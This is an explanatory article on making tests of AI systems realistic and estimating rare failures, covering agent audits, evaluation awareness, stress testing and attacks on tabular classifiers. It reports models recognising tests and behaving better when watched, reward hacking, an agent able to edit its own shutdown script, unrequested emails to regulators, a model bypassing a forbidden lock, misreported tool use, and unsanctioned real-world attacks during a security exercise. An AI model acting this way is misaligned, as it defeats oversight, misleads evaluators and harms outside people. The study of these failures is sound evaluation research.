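The generators were trained only on the first message of each conversation, so they can't produce a failure that develops over twenty turns or depends on an uploaded document. (Audits that simulate whole conversations have their own problems with realism.) The people whose messages appear in public chat datasets may also ask for different things than a company's employees do, so a tester of the travel-claims model would need to train the generators on claims. The team also removed exact duplicates and some repetitive spam, so the generators assign too low a probability to messages that many people send word for word.

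The query generator sometimes writes messages that don't fit the category description. One description covered advertisements reflecting the attitudes of the early 20th century, but two of the three messages that the paper prints for it are about the 1950s. The failure rate is measured on the messages the generator wrote, so a developer who reads only the description could look for the problem in the wrong place.

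Some of the reported failures came from realistic, valid inputs, but it is debatable whether the oracle should count them as failures. When users asked in Chinese for a casual essay about the Spring Festival, Claude Sonnet 4 often wrote about its childhood and its parents. This breaks the principle that the assistant should not imply it has a life history. But a first-person essay is a normal response to that request, and a user who planned to hand it to a teacher could not have used one about being a language model. The advertisements are debatable too, because the users had asked for an authentic portrayal of attitudes that were often sexist.

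## Must tests of AI agents resemble real use?

An AI agent is a language model that works through tools, for example by running code or sending email, and may take many steps to finish a task. Its input is a whole situation instead of a single message. Suppose the company with the travel-claims model lets it pay claims without asking anyone. At each step, the model then receives:

- the system prompt, which contains the company's standing instructions
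- a description of each tool, such as one that searches old claims and one that sends money
- the files and emails it has opened
- the messages staff have sent it
- a record of its own earlier actions and their results

A tester can't write all of this in advance, because the later parts depend on what the agent does. If the agent searches the old claims, the test has to return results that agree with what the agent saw twenty steps earlier. Any part can also reveal that the situation is artificial. For example, a well-formed archive would still look artificial if every hotel bill in it were a round number, because no real company has an archive like that.

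Tests of classifiers and driving systems need realism mainly because a failure on an unrealistic input may never happen in use. Tests of agents need it for this reason and because the agent may notice artificial details and change its behaviour.

### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. The round hotel bills are part of the input *x*, and an agent that recognizes the test from them may handle *x* correctly but fail on the same claim with ordinary bills.

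Models now commonly recognise that they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) draws on tests that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran on new models before their release, and concludes that several of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected. According to 凤凰网's account of the report, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs of one test, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within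 a few months.

A model can consider that it is being tested without changing its behavior. Anthropic's own audits of Mythos 5.2 used readings of the model's internal activity and counted only cases where this awareness shaped a concrete choice. They found such cases in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gave little indication of whether those choices made the model behave better or worse.

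Several experiments found that models behave better when they think they are being observed, as one would expect. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) reported that suppressing models' awareness of being tested made them do more covert harm, and that adding it made them do less. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task on which models tend to cheat, saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%.

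At OpenAI, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the other direction. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, all six models they compared did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed its success rate substantially. Naming the wrong objective moved the rate in the opposite direction from naming the right one. An agent that mistakes a test of caution for a test of persistence might push past a warning that it would have obeyed in real use. An evaluator therefore can't correct for awareness by assuming that an agent always does worse in real use than in the test.

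### How often does an audit pass for real?

Many developers test agents with Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic that uses three language models. The auditor plays the user and the surroundings, the target is the model under test, and the judge scores the result. An audit works as follows:

1. The tester writes a seed, which here is a short description of a scenario, such as an instruction to find out whether a coding agent will cheat.
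2. The auditor writes a system prompt and tool descriptions, and sends the target its first message.
3. When the target uses a tool, the auditor invents the result.
4. The auditor can return to an earlier point and try another approach, which starts a new branch.
5. The judge reads the transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on qualities such as how concerning the target's behaviour was.

Researchers first checked the realism of audits by searching the target's written reasoning for signs of suspicion. This misses any suspicion the model doesn't write down, and OpenAI has found that agents write noticeably less reasoning once they know a monitor is watching (also reported by 凤凰网). Researchers can instead ask a model to rate whether a single transcript is a test, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes confidently rated real programming sessions as tests.

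Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, therefore used comparisons. They showed a judge two transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and asked which was more realistic. The realism win rate is

pairs in which the judge picks the audit ÷ all pairs.

If a tester pairs one audit with each of 25 real transcripts and the judge picks the audit twice, the audit's win rate is 2/25, or 8%. A judge that could not tell audits from real use would have to guess, so the rate would be about 50%.

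### Real files and realistic messages

Kissane and colleagues used this measure on audits for reward hacking, which means satisfying a check without doing the task behind it. In each scenario, a user asked a coding agent to make a failing test pass without changing it. The code had a real bug, but the test also contained a condition that no fix could meet. The researchers gave the auditor a library of real system prompts, tool descriptions and codebases to copy or adapt, so it no longer had to invent everything.

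They ran 50 audits with each version of Petri and compared every audit with 25 real sessions, for 1,250 pairs per version. Standard Petri won 4.6% of its pairs, and Petri with the library won 32.8%. With the library, the judge was much less likely to call an audit "too clean", but it flagged inconsistent tool results slightly more often, probably because the auditor had more trouble keeping track of the larger environments.

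The extra realism did not significantly change how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated. This is only partly reassuring, because with 50 audits in each group, a difference of ten percentage points could easily go unnoticed. The judge still identified the audit in two out of three pairs, and Kissane and colleagues note that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain whether it is being tested.

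Real files helped much less when the task itself looked suspicious. In one scenario, an agent with administrator rights works through a list of small coding jobs, then receives an alert that a newer model will replace it. It can edit the script that will shut it down. Even with the library, the win rate was close to zero against a mixture of real transcripts. Rewriting the seed around a detailed machine-learning project raised the rate to 15.0%, and then adding the library raised it only to 19.3%.

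In a companion experiment, the researchers tried to improve the user's messages instead. They showed a Llama model without chat training many real messages from chatbot users, each with a short description, so that it could write new messages from descriptions. The auditor used this generator in five scenarios that tested for sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear. The opening messages, judged on their own, had a win rate of 47%, up from 23%, but the full audits did not become more realistic. The judge mostly objected to the harmful subject matter and to the way the conversations escalated, neither of which depends on the wording of a message. Natural wording therefore matters less in such audits than in a search for single prompts or categories of prompts.

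### Searching for a more realistic audit

Since a judge can compare two versions of an audit, the auditor can also search for the more realistic one. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, call their version of this search critique refinement. Before each of the auditor's actions, it does the following:

1. The auditor drafts four candidates for its next message or tool result.
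2. For each draft, a copy of the target model suggests how to make it look more like real use, and the auditor revises it.
3. Another copy of the target compares the old and new versions and keeps the more realistic one.
4. After two rounds of revision, the four surviving candidates compete in pairs, and the audit continues with the winner.

The researchers ran this on 149 seeds. "Concerning behaviour" is the judge's overall score for misconduct.

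| Target model | Win rate, standard Petri | Win rate, critique refinement | Concerning behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | Rose |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | Rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | Fell |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | Rose |

The win rate roughly tripled or better for the first three models, but it stayed far below 50% for all four. The same kind of model guided the search and judged its results, so some of the gain may come from exploiting the judge's weaknesses, as in image searches that use a validator's score. The gain still seems partly real. The target is a reasonable judge because it is the model whose suspicion matters, and two other models that read the transcripts found that the targets voiced less suspicion.

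The team's other technique, DISH, puts the target inside a real coding program such as Claude Code, which supplies the genuine system prompt, tool descriptions and automatic reminders. On coding scenarios, DISH raised Sonnet 4.6's win rate from 9% to 21%, but four other models reached only 2% or 3%. Combining the two techniques worked better than using either alone for every model.

Greater realism also changed which failures appeared. In the standard audits, GPT-5.5's worst behaviour was often drastic action nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator. It did this when it had found documented wrongdoing, been bluntly ordered to stand down and had no human to contact. The realistic audits never combined these conditions, and GPT-5.5 raised its concerns through the channels it had. Sonnet 4.6 behaved worse in the realistic audits, where it more often went along with harm that a plausible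 superior had placed inside routine work. In the standard audits of the same seeds, the harm was obvious from the request and the model refused.

Part of this change came from audits drifting away from their seeds, because the most natural next step in a conversation is seldom the one that serves the test. The drift was worst with GPT-5.5, whose suggestions kept to the audit's purpose only 9% of the time, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. Searching for realism can therefore produce a believable conversation that no longer tests what the evaluator meant to test. Win rates still rose on seeds where the audits stayed on topic, so drift doesn't explain the whole gain.

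Critique refinement takes a lot of computing power, and a tester could use the same amount on a longer search. Ahlqvist and colleagues let standard Petri run for 235 turns instead of 30, spread over several branches. The most concerning branch scored higher for misconduct than the refined audit did, but it was much less realistic. Picking the most realistic branch instead didn't close the gap in realism. On Sonnet 4.6, that branch won 18% of comparisons, while the refined audits won 28%. Some of the extra misconduct comes from choosing the worst of several attempts, which is a fair way to look for failures but a poor way to estimate how often they occur. The researchers recommend more branches for finding as much misconduct as possible in current models, and more realism for an evaluator who worries that a model is behaving well only because it recognises the test.

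### Starting from a real session

An auditor has less to invent if the test begins partway through real work. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) take a public recording of a programmer working with a coding agent and cut it at a natural point. The auditor then continues as the user for up to three exchanges and steers the session towards a chosen situation. For example, the agent's own password fails while a colleague's valid one is in a nearby file, or the file that the agent has to change is locked.

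In a sample of 90 audits, the continuations had a win rate of 42%, compared with 29% for audits that the auditor built from scratch. The real sessions that supplied the openings had a win rate of 43% against other real sessions, so the realistic target for these audits was 43%, not 50%. In 900 audits, none of the three target models said outright that it was in a test, though in five audits the model seemed unsure.

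But the judge reads the real opening and the artificial continuation together, so a long real opening could hide a short, clumsy continuation, much as 200 ordinary words can hide ten nonsense words from a perplexity check. Lim and Neo's figures are consistent with this concern, as 92% of the variation in win rates came from which session the audit started with.

The 29% for audits built from scratch is also far above the 4.6% that Kissane and colleagues measured for standard Petri. The two teams used different judges, scenarios and real transcripts, and the second team found that judges vary greatly in how well they spot tests. A win rate is therefore informative only when compared with others from the same judge and real transcripts.

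Developers can use their own traffic to make tests realistic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, from OpenAI, starts from production conversations with identifying details removed and simulates how a new model would behave in them. Outside evaluators rarely have such records, and even developers have none for situations that have not arisen yet.

### Are contrived scenarios valid tests?

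Some critics think that staged dilemmas like the shutdown scenario reveal little about real use. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a report from the UK AI Security Institute, examines the evidence that models scheme, or covertly and strategically pursue goals of their own. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* quotes the institute's complaint that many of these tests "hinge on anecdotal evidence" and lack hypotheses and control conditions. Without a control, a tester can't tell whether an agent that edits the shutdown script is trying to avoid replacement or following a story in which every detail points to the script.

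GPT-5.5's emails to regulators give this criticism some support, because the model stopped sending them when the audits became more believable. But the result also fits the opposite view. A real company can have documented wrongdoing, a manager who orders silence and nobody else to contact, so making the audits more realistic may have removed a rare but valid input and caused the evaluator to miss a real failure.

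Defenders of contrived tests argue that rare, high-stakes situations matter most and look odd by nature. Kissane and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 compare real transcripts with each other and found good evidence that such situations do look odd. The model rated real conversations with harmful requests as the least realistic, ordinary programming sessions as the most realistic, and conversations with vulnerable users in between. Gemini 3 Pro had less of this bias.

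A realism filter, like any other validator, can therefore reject valid inputs, and it does so for the harmful scenarios that matter most. Suppose real harmful conversations win only 15% of realism comparisons under some judge, and a tester discards every audit with a win rate below 20%. The tester would throw out harmful scenarios that look exactly like real ones and keep the harmless ones. Comparing harmful audits only with real harmful conversations would avoid this.

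The judge's reasons can also help separate good objections from bad ones. In the companion experiment, when the judge mistook a real conversation for a test, it often cited harmful content but rarely unnatural escalation. Unnatural escalation is therefore a better reason than harmful content to reject an audit.

A model can also cause real harm in a situation it believes is fake. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 access to the real internet and asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one case it attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software or services they rely on.

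In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat misconduct as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

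This is a strong argument against dismissing a failure because the model suspected a test. It doesn't justify every staged dilemma, because the incident began with an ordinary security exercise and involved no story about wrongdoing or replacement. It also doesn't address models that behave well only because they suspect a test. *The safe-to-dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* argues that checking any measure of evaluation awareness requires data from deployment, so better simulation alone can't settle whether good behaviour will continue in deployment.

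The complaint about missing controls is easier to address. Lim and Neo repeated the locked-file scenario after adding a rule against bypassing the lock to the project's instructions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped bypassing it entirely, while Kimi K3 continued. The comparison shows that the first two models had bypassed the lock only when no rule forbade it, whereas Kimi K3 did so despite an explicit rule.

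## Should inputs be weighted by how likely they are?

A valid set gives every input a yes or a no. This is awkward for agent tests, where a realism threshold strict enough to remove clumsy audits can also remove genuine but unusual situations. An evaluator can instead give each input *x* a probability *P*(*x*), the chance that the next input the system receives will be *x*. The expected number of failures among *N* inputs then follows as it did for categories of prompts:

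expected failures = *N* · Σ *P*(*x*) · *P*(failure | *x*),

where the sum runs over all inputs. An odd input still counts, but only a little, so nobody has to decide exactly where odd becomes invalid.

A failure rate weighted by input likelihood is also easier to act on than a robustness score. At a rate of one failure per ten million queries, a service that answers 100 million queries a day would fail about ten times a day. Worst-case robustness can't be used to estimate this, because it counts a seed as lost regardless of how often the failing input occurs.

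Weighting doesn't settle the right answer for ambiguous inputs, such as a digit halfway between a 4 and a 9.

### Operational profiles

Reliability engineers list the kinds of work a system does and the share of its use that each accounts for. They call this list an operational profile. For the travel-claims model, it might look like this, with failure rates from a separate test of each type:

| Type of claim | Share of claims | Failure rate | Failures per 100,000 claims |
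|---|---|---|---|
| Complete claim | 95% | 0.1% | 95 |
| Claim with a missing field | 4.9% | 1% | 49 |
| Pasted email thread | 0.1% | 20% | 20 |

The overall failure rate is 164 per 100,000, or about 0.16%. A tester who ran equal numbers of each input type and took the average would report 7%. The model's failure rate is highest on pasted threads, but complete claims cause most of the failures because they are so much more common.

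*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* in effect uses a random sample of real ChatGPT conversations as the profile. The researchers cut each conversation off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. A second model checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the researchers repeated the measurements on real traffic.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that, across several GPT-5 models, the typical prediction of how often a behavior would occur was wrong by a factor of 1.5. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. The behavior was "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator but presents this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2.

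For GPT-5.4, assuming that every rate would match the previous model's worked about as well overall as the simulation, which was closer in 11 of the 20 categories. The simulation was closer in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, so it seems most useful when behaviour changes.

Random samples also miss rare failures. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a tester sees no failures in *n* random tests, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. So after a million conversations without a failure, a system that handles 100 million queries a day could still fail about 300 times a day.

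### Searching for the most likely failure

Adaptive stress testing looks for rare failures directly and prefers the likeliest one, which discourages contrived crashes such as last-moment swerves. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, look for the sequence of disturbances *x*₀, *x*₁, … that ends in a failure and has the highest probability

*p*(*x*₀ | *s*₀) · *p*(*x*₁ | *s*₁) · …,

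where *s*ₜ is the situation at step *t*. A disturbance is anything outside the tested system's control, such as wind or another pilot's turn. A learning program chooses the disturbances and receives a score:

1. For each disturbance, it receives the logarithm of that disturbance's probability, so unlikely disturbances cost more.
2. If the run ends in a failure, it receives a fixed bonus.
3. If the run ends safely, it loses points according to how far the system was from failing, which steers it towards near misses.

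Suppose three ordinary turns, each with a probability of 0.1, lead to a collision. Together they have a probability of 0.001. A single violent manoeuvre with a probability of 0.00001 also leads to a collision. The search ranks the three turns higher because they are 100 times as likely.

Lee and colleagues searched for near-collisions in simulated encounters to test a prototype of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They drew the starting positions and the pilots' intended movements from a statistical model of US radar data. The search found a near-collision, with the aircraft within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, in 18 of 100 encounters. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, random simulation found none.

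The failures would still be very rare in real flying, and some would be even rarer than in the model. The simulator left out the early warnings pilots get about nearby aircraft, so it overestimated how often a pilot would suddenly manoeuvre towards one.

The most likely path to a failure may not belong to the most common kind of failure. Suppose a head-on collision can happen in one way, with a probability of 0.001, and a rear-end collision can happen in 10,000 slightly different ways, each with a probability of 0.000001. The head-on path is the most likely single path, but rear-end collisions are ten times as likely overall. Adaptive stress testing, which searches for the most likely path, therefore finds failures to fix but does not give a failure rate.

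Hardy, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ASTPrompter*, applied the method to language models. They trained one model to continue harmless Reddit conversations in ways that led another model to write unsafe text. The reward combined how unsafe the text was with

*γ* · (log-probability of the prompt ÷ its length),

so a larger *γ* favours likelier prompts. Against Llama-3.1 8B, they report 5.1 times the success rate of earlier work, with prompts 2.1 times as likely. But this is the probability that the tested model would write the prompt itself, which, like other naturalness scores from language models, is only a rough guide to what users type.

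### Oversampling and reweighting

Importance sampling provides a failure rate as well as examples. The tester deliberately draws too many of the inputs that seem likely to fail, then gives each one less weight to compensate. If *T*(*x*) is the probability of drawing *x* in the test, the estimated failure rate from *n* inputs is

(1/*n*) · Σ *w*(*x*) · fail(*x*), with *w*(*x*) = *P*(*x*)/*T*(*x*),

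where fail(*x*) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the travel-claims model fails only on pasted email threads. These still make up 0.1% of claims, and the model fails on 20% of those threads. The tester can test 1,000 claims.

| | Random sample | Half pasted threads |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of threads | 1 | 500 |
| Expected failures | 0.2 | 100 |
| Weight of each failure | 1 | 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 |
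| Average estimate of the failure rate | 0.2/1,000 = 0.02% | 100 × 0.002/1,000 = 0.02% |

Both methods give the right answer on average, but the random sample has an 82% chance of containing no failures at all.

The method works well only if the tester has guessed correctly where the failures are. The ordinary claims in the oversampled test each have a weight of about 2, so one unexpected failure among them would add 0.2 percentage points, ten times the whole estimate. OpenAI's researchers suggest oversampling and correcting in this way to extend their simulation to rarer failures.

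### Extrapolating from a small test

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues estimate the risk from queries that a small test is unlikely to contain. A language model can answer the same query differently each time, so a query that got a safe answer once may get a harmful one on the thousandth attempt. The paper calls the chance that a query produces a given behaviour the query's elicitation probability. Much of the risk in a large deployment comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities.

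Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* reaches. The researchers found that the highest values roughly follow

−log *Q*(*n*) = *C* · *n*^(−*k*),

and they fit the constants *C* and *k* to the ten highest values in the test. Suppose *Q*(100) is 10⁻⁴ and *Q*(1,000) is 10⁻³. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3, so the formula shrinks it by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in *n*. It predicts about 10^(−2.25), or 0.6%, for the riskiest query in 10,000, and about 10^(−1.69), or 2%, for the riskiest in 100,000.

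The team tested this on requests for instructions for making dangerous substances. When they used a test of 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the measured value. Over a wider range of test sizes, 72% were that close. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Low forecasts are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is.

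These results come from favourable conditions. A language model wrote all the queries, and the small test and the simulated deployment drew their queries from the same source. Most of the forecasts were also for the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes less compute to calculate than how often a model gives any harmful answer.

### Splitting a small probability into larger ones

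Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues measure rare behaviour in stages in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. One of their questions is how often a random prompt makes a model write at least 20,000 tokens:

1. Send the model 1,000 random prompts and keep the 100 that produce the longest responses.
2. Make small random changes to these prompts, rejecting any change that brings the response below the length of the shortest of the 100.
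3. Keep the top tenth of the new group and repeat with the higher minimum length.
4. When enough responses reach 20,000 tokens, multiply the shares from all the stages.

For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the minimum rose from 878 to 1,719 to 8,118 tokens. About a third of the last group reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimated probability was 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or roughly 3 in 10,000. The estimate took 3,700 prompts.

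The estimate depends heavily on what counts as a random prompt. The researchers turned random numbers into strings of 40 tokens, using another language model's internal map of tokens. Changing the model that supplied the map changed some estimates by a factor of up to about 100. The estimated chance that Qwen3.8-27B would fall into severe repetition was 5% with one map and 0.09% with another. The researchers therefore recommend using the figures to compare models on the same prompts, not to predict failures in real use.

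In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) keep the prompt fixed and split the replies instead. Their method starts many replies with equal weights and pauses them at intervals. It groups the partial replies by signs that they may turn bad, then copies replies in sparse groups and drops some from crowded ones, keeping each group's total weight the same. For example, if a partial reply with a weight of 0.01 is alone in its group and becomes five copies, each copy has a weight of 0.002. At the end, the tester adds up the weights of the bad replies.

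This gives the right answer on average however the replies are grouped, but a poor grouping makes individual runs unreliable. In one test, a small story-writing model produced a toxic story about 1.24 times in 100,000, measured over more than a million ordinary samples. With one of the better groupings, the method averaged 1.25 in 100,000 using 14,336 samples. The runs still varied by more than the estimate, and the method was only about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling. Grouping by toxicity score alone was less efficient than ordinary sampling.

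Weighted ensemble sampling is more useful when the oracle may change. Liu and colleagues broadened the definition of a toxic story and reused their old samples. For the broadest definition, their estimates were off by 1% to 14%, while those from two methods based on importance sampling were off by about 60%. Those two methods had concentrated on stories that met the original definition, so they produced too few of the newly included ones.

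### Would the model have written that reply?

Testers can also require the output to be plausible. If a tester begins a model's reply with "Certainly, I'll approve this fraudulent claim" and the model continues, the transcript contains a failure that the model might never have started by itself. A transcript is useful to a developer studying failures in ordinary use if the model could plausibly have produced all of it.

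A tester who can see the model's token probabilities can search for such transcripts. At each step, the tester calculates the probabilities of possible next tokens twice, once normally and once with an added instruction to misbehave, and favours tokens that are plausible both times. Suppose the travel-claims model is answering a claim for 700 euros, which it should reject.

| Next word | Normal probability | Probability with the instruction | Chance in the search |
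|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 97% | 5% | 73% |
| Approved | 2% | 90% | 27% |
| Congratulations | 0.1% | 4% | 0% |

The last column multiplies the first two probabilities and rescales the products to add up to 100%. It excludes "Congratulations" because the tester set a minimum normal probability of 1%. The search now finds the wrong approval about 13 times as often, but the tester can recover its true frequency by weighting each occurrence by 0.02/0.27.

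A minimum probability for each token doesn't guarantee that the whole reply is likely. A reply with ten tokens at the 1% minimum has a total probability of at most 10⁻²⁰. The minimum also rules out every failure that begins with a rarer token, so a reweighted failure rate would be too low.

### When the usage shares are unknown or change

All these methods need some version of *P*. OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally cannot see the private conversations that would supply it, but public data can partly replace them. When OpenAI's researchers repeated their simulation with WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The results still correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

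Usage also changes after a release, because people try new things with a more capable model. In the GPT-5.4 study, these changes mattered less than differences between the simulation and the real product. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. But the study compared successive versions of the same chat product, and the researchers warn against assuming similar accuracy when a model gains major new abilities.

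If an evaluator publishes the failure rate for each type of input separately from its share, readers can update the estimates when the shares change. For example, if pasted threads rise from 0.1% to 1% of claims, anyone can change the table's figure for pasted threads from 20 failures per 100,000 claims to 200 without running a new test.

### Attackers choose unlikely inputs

An input's past frequency is a poor guide to how often attackers will send it. Suppose someone discovers a meaningless string that makes a chatbot answer any request. Its probability in last month's traffic was practically zero. If the string spreads online and appears in one of every 100,000 messages, a service that handles 100 million messages a day will receive it 1,000 times daily.

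Evaluators can also try to model attackers. Jones and colleagues did this when they generated requests for dangerous instructions, but their simulated attackers didn't learn from failed attempts, whereas real attackers can. Of the three standards for deciding which inputs are valid, ordinary use is therefore the one best suited to weighting by past use.

### Rare failures with catastrophic costs

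Failures can rank differently by expected cost than by likelihood. A failure that occurs once in 1,000 queries and costs 10 euros has an expected cost of 1 cent per query. One that occurs once in ten million queries and costs a million euros has an expected cost of 10 cents per query. A search for the most likely failure would return the first, which has the lower expected cost. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) addresses this by including severity as well as likelihood in the search's reward.

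The estimates are least reliable where the costs are highest. Eshra and colleagues claim accuracy only for probabilities they could check by direct sampling, and a failure rate of one in ten million is far below that range. Jones and colleagues count a forecast as fairly good if it is within a factor of ten. An error that large would put the expected cost of the rare failure between 1 cent and 1 euro per query. In this example, the decision is still easy, because even the lowest figure equals the cost of the common failure. If the possible error were a factor of 1,000, the estimate could not show which failure to fix first.

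## How much does the definition change measured robustness?

A validity rule can affect a robustness score because it determines which failures the evaluator counts and can steer the search towards those failures.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 seeds correctly, and a search that ignores the rules reports a failure for 900 of them. A reliable check then finds that 540 of these failures, or 60%, are invalid. The evaluator could score the invalid failures in three ways:

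| Treatment of the 540 invalid failures | Calculation | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 100 / 1,000 | 10% |
| Count them as survived | (100 + 540) / 1,000 | 64% |
| Drop those seeds | 100 / (1,000 − 540) | 22% |

The evaluator then runs a new search that stays within the rules from the start. It finds valid failures for 800 seeds, so robust accuracy is 20%.

Assume for simplicity that the new search misses nothing and that its 800 seeds are all among the original 900. Counting invalid failures makes the 10% too low, because on 100 seeds the model fails only on invalid inputs. Discarding those failures after a search that ignored the rules makes the 64% far too high, because 440 of the 540 seeds also had a valid failure that the original search didn't find.

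Dropping the seeds gives 22%, which is close to 20% only by luck. Dropping them works if they have valid failures about as often as the other seeds. If only 40 of the 540 dropped seeds had a valid failure, robust accuracy would be 60%, but dropping them would still give 22%.

The 64% is still useful as an upper limit on robustness, because the original search found valid failures for 360 seeds and further searching could only add to that number.

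Even the 20% figure is correct only if every valid failure is a real mistake. In the loan example, changing the term from 36 to 60 months obeyed every rule but may have made "approve" the right answer. If the right answer had changed in 200 of the 800 failures, robust accuracy could be anywhere from 20% to 40%, because those 200 seeds might have other failures that the search didn't look for.

A weak search can make a model look more robust than it is, even when invalid failures count against it. In the 2021 loan experiments by Simonetto and colleagues, robust accuracy under the image attack was 77.8% if rule-breaking applications counted as failures and 100% if they counted as survived. The evolutionary search found far more failures and lowered robust accuracy to about 2.5%, even though it was limited to applications that followed the rules.

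### One detector, six attacks

In later work, Simonetto and colleagues tested a TabTransformer, a neural network for tables, that detects phishing links. They altered real phishing links and counted every invalid result as a correct answer by the detector. On unaltered links, the detector was right 93.6% of the time.

| Attack | Takes relations between fields into account | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
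| LowProFool | No | 93.6% |
| BF* | No | 93.2% |
| CPGD | Yes | 91.9% |
| MOEVA | Yes | 18.2% |
| CAPGD | Yes | 10.9% |
| CAA | Yes | 8.9% |

LowProFool found no valid failures, so an evaluator who used only this attack would report that altering the links made no difference. CAA, which found the most, runs CAPGD first and then runs MOEVA, a slower evolutionary search, on the seeds that CAPGD could not break. This took 17 seconds, compared with 75 seconds for MOEVA alone.

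All six attacks faced the same rules and scoring, so the fall from 93.6% to 8.9% came from differences in how they search, not from the definition of *V*. CPGD penalises broken rules, as its successor CAPGD does, but it reduces its step size on a fixed schedule and rarely finds a valid failure.

The length of the search can matter just as much. On botnet traffic, which comes from networks of hijacked computers, a model called RLN kept 94.0% robust accuracy against CAA with its usual 100 rounds of evolutionary search. RLN's robust accuracy fell below 40% with 200 rounds and to zero with 1,000. The models TabTransformer and STG stayed robust throughout.

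### When the ranking changes

If every model's score fell by about the same amount, these differences would matter less, because an evaluator could still pick the best model. *Tabular Bench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) checked this on more than 200 models. It attacked each model twice, once using the rules and once without them, and again counted invalid results as failed attacks. The table shows five types of network with standard training.

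| Model | Phishing, rules ignored | Phishing, rules followed | Loans, rules ignored | Loans, rules followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLN | 90.1% | 10.8% | 68.3% | 0.0% |
| TabTransformer | 82.5% | 8.9% | 69.5% | 7.9% |
| STG | 59.6% | 58.0% | 66.4% | 53.6% |
| VIME | 53.3% | 49.5% | 67.0% | 2.4% |
| TabNet | 29.9% | 11.0% | 67.4% | 0.4% |

On phishing links, RLN and TabTransformer did best against the attack that ignored the rules for valid inputs and worst against the attack that followed them. A buyer who chose RLN for its 90.1% accuracy under the first attack would get a detector that the second attack fools on most links. STG would have kept 58.0% accuracy under the second attack.

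The loan results are even more misleading. When the attack ignored the rules, it found no valid failures for any of the five models, so their scores equal their accuracy on unaltered applications. STG ranks last by that measure, but it was the only model to score above 8% when the attack followed the rules. On botnet traffic, TabNet's score fell from 96.1% to zero.

Simonetto and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of robustness are unrelated under standard training, but this does not hold for all of their data. On hospital records, the correlation between the two scores was 0.62, and the same two models were the top two by both measures. But an evaluator can't know in advance which datasets will show this agreement.

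The two scores agree more often after adversarial training, which means training a model on altered inputs as well as real ones. On phishing links, the scores were then within three percentage points of each other for all five models and gave the same ranking. On loans, however, VIME still scored 65.5% against the attack that ignored the rules and 10.4% against the one that followed them.

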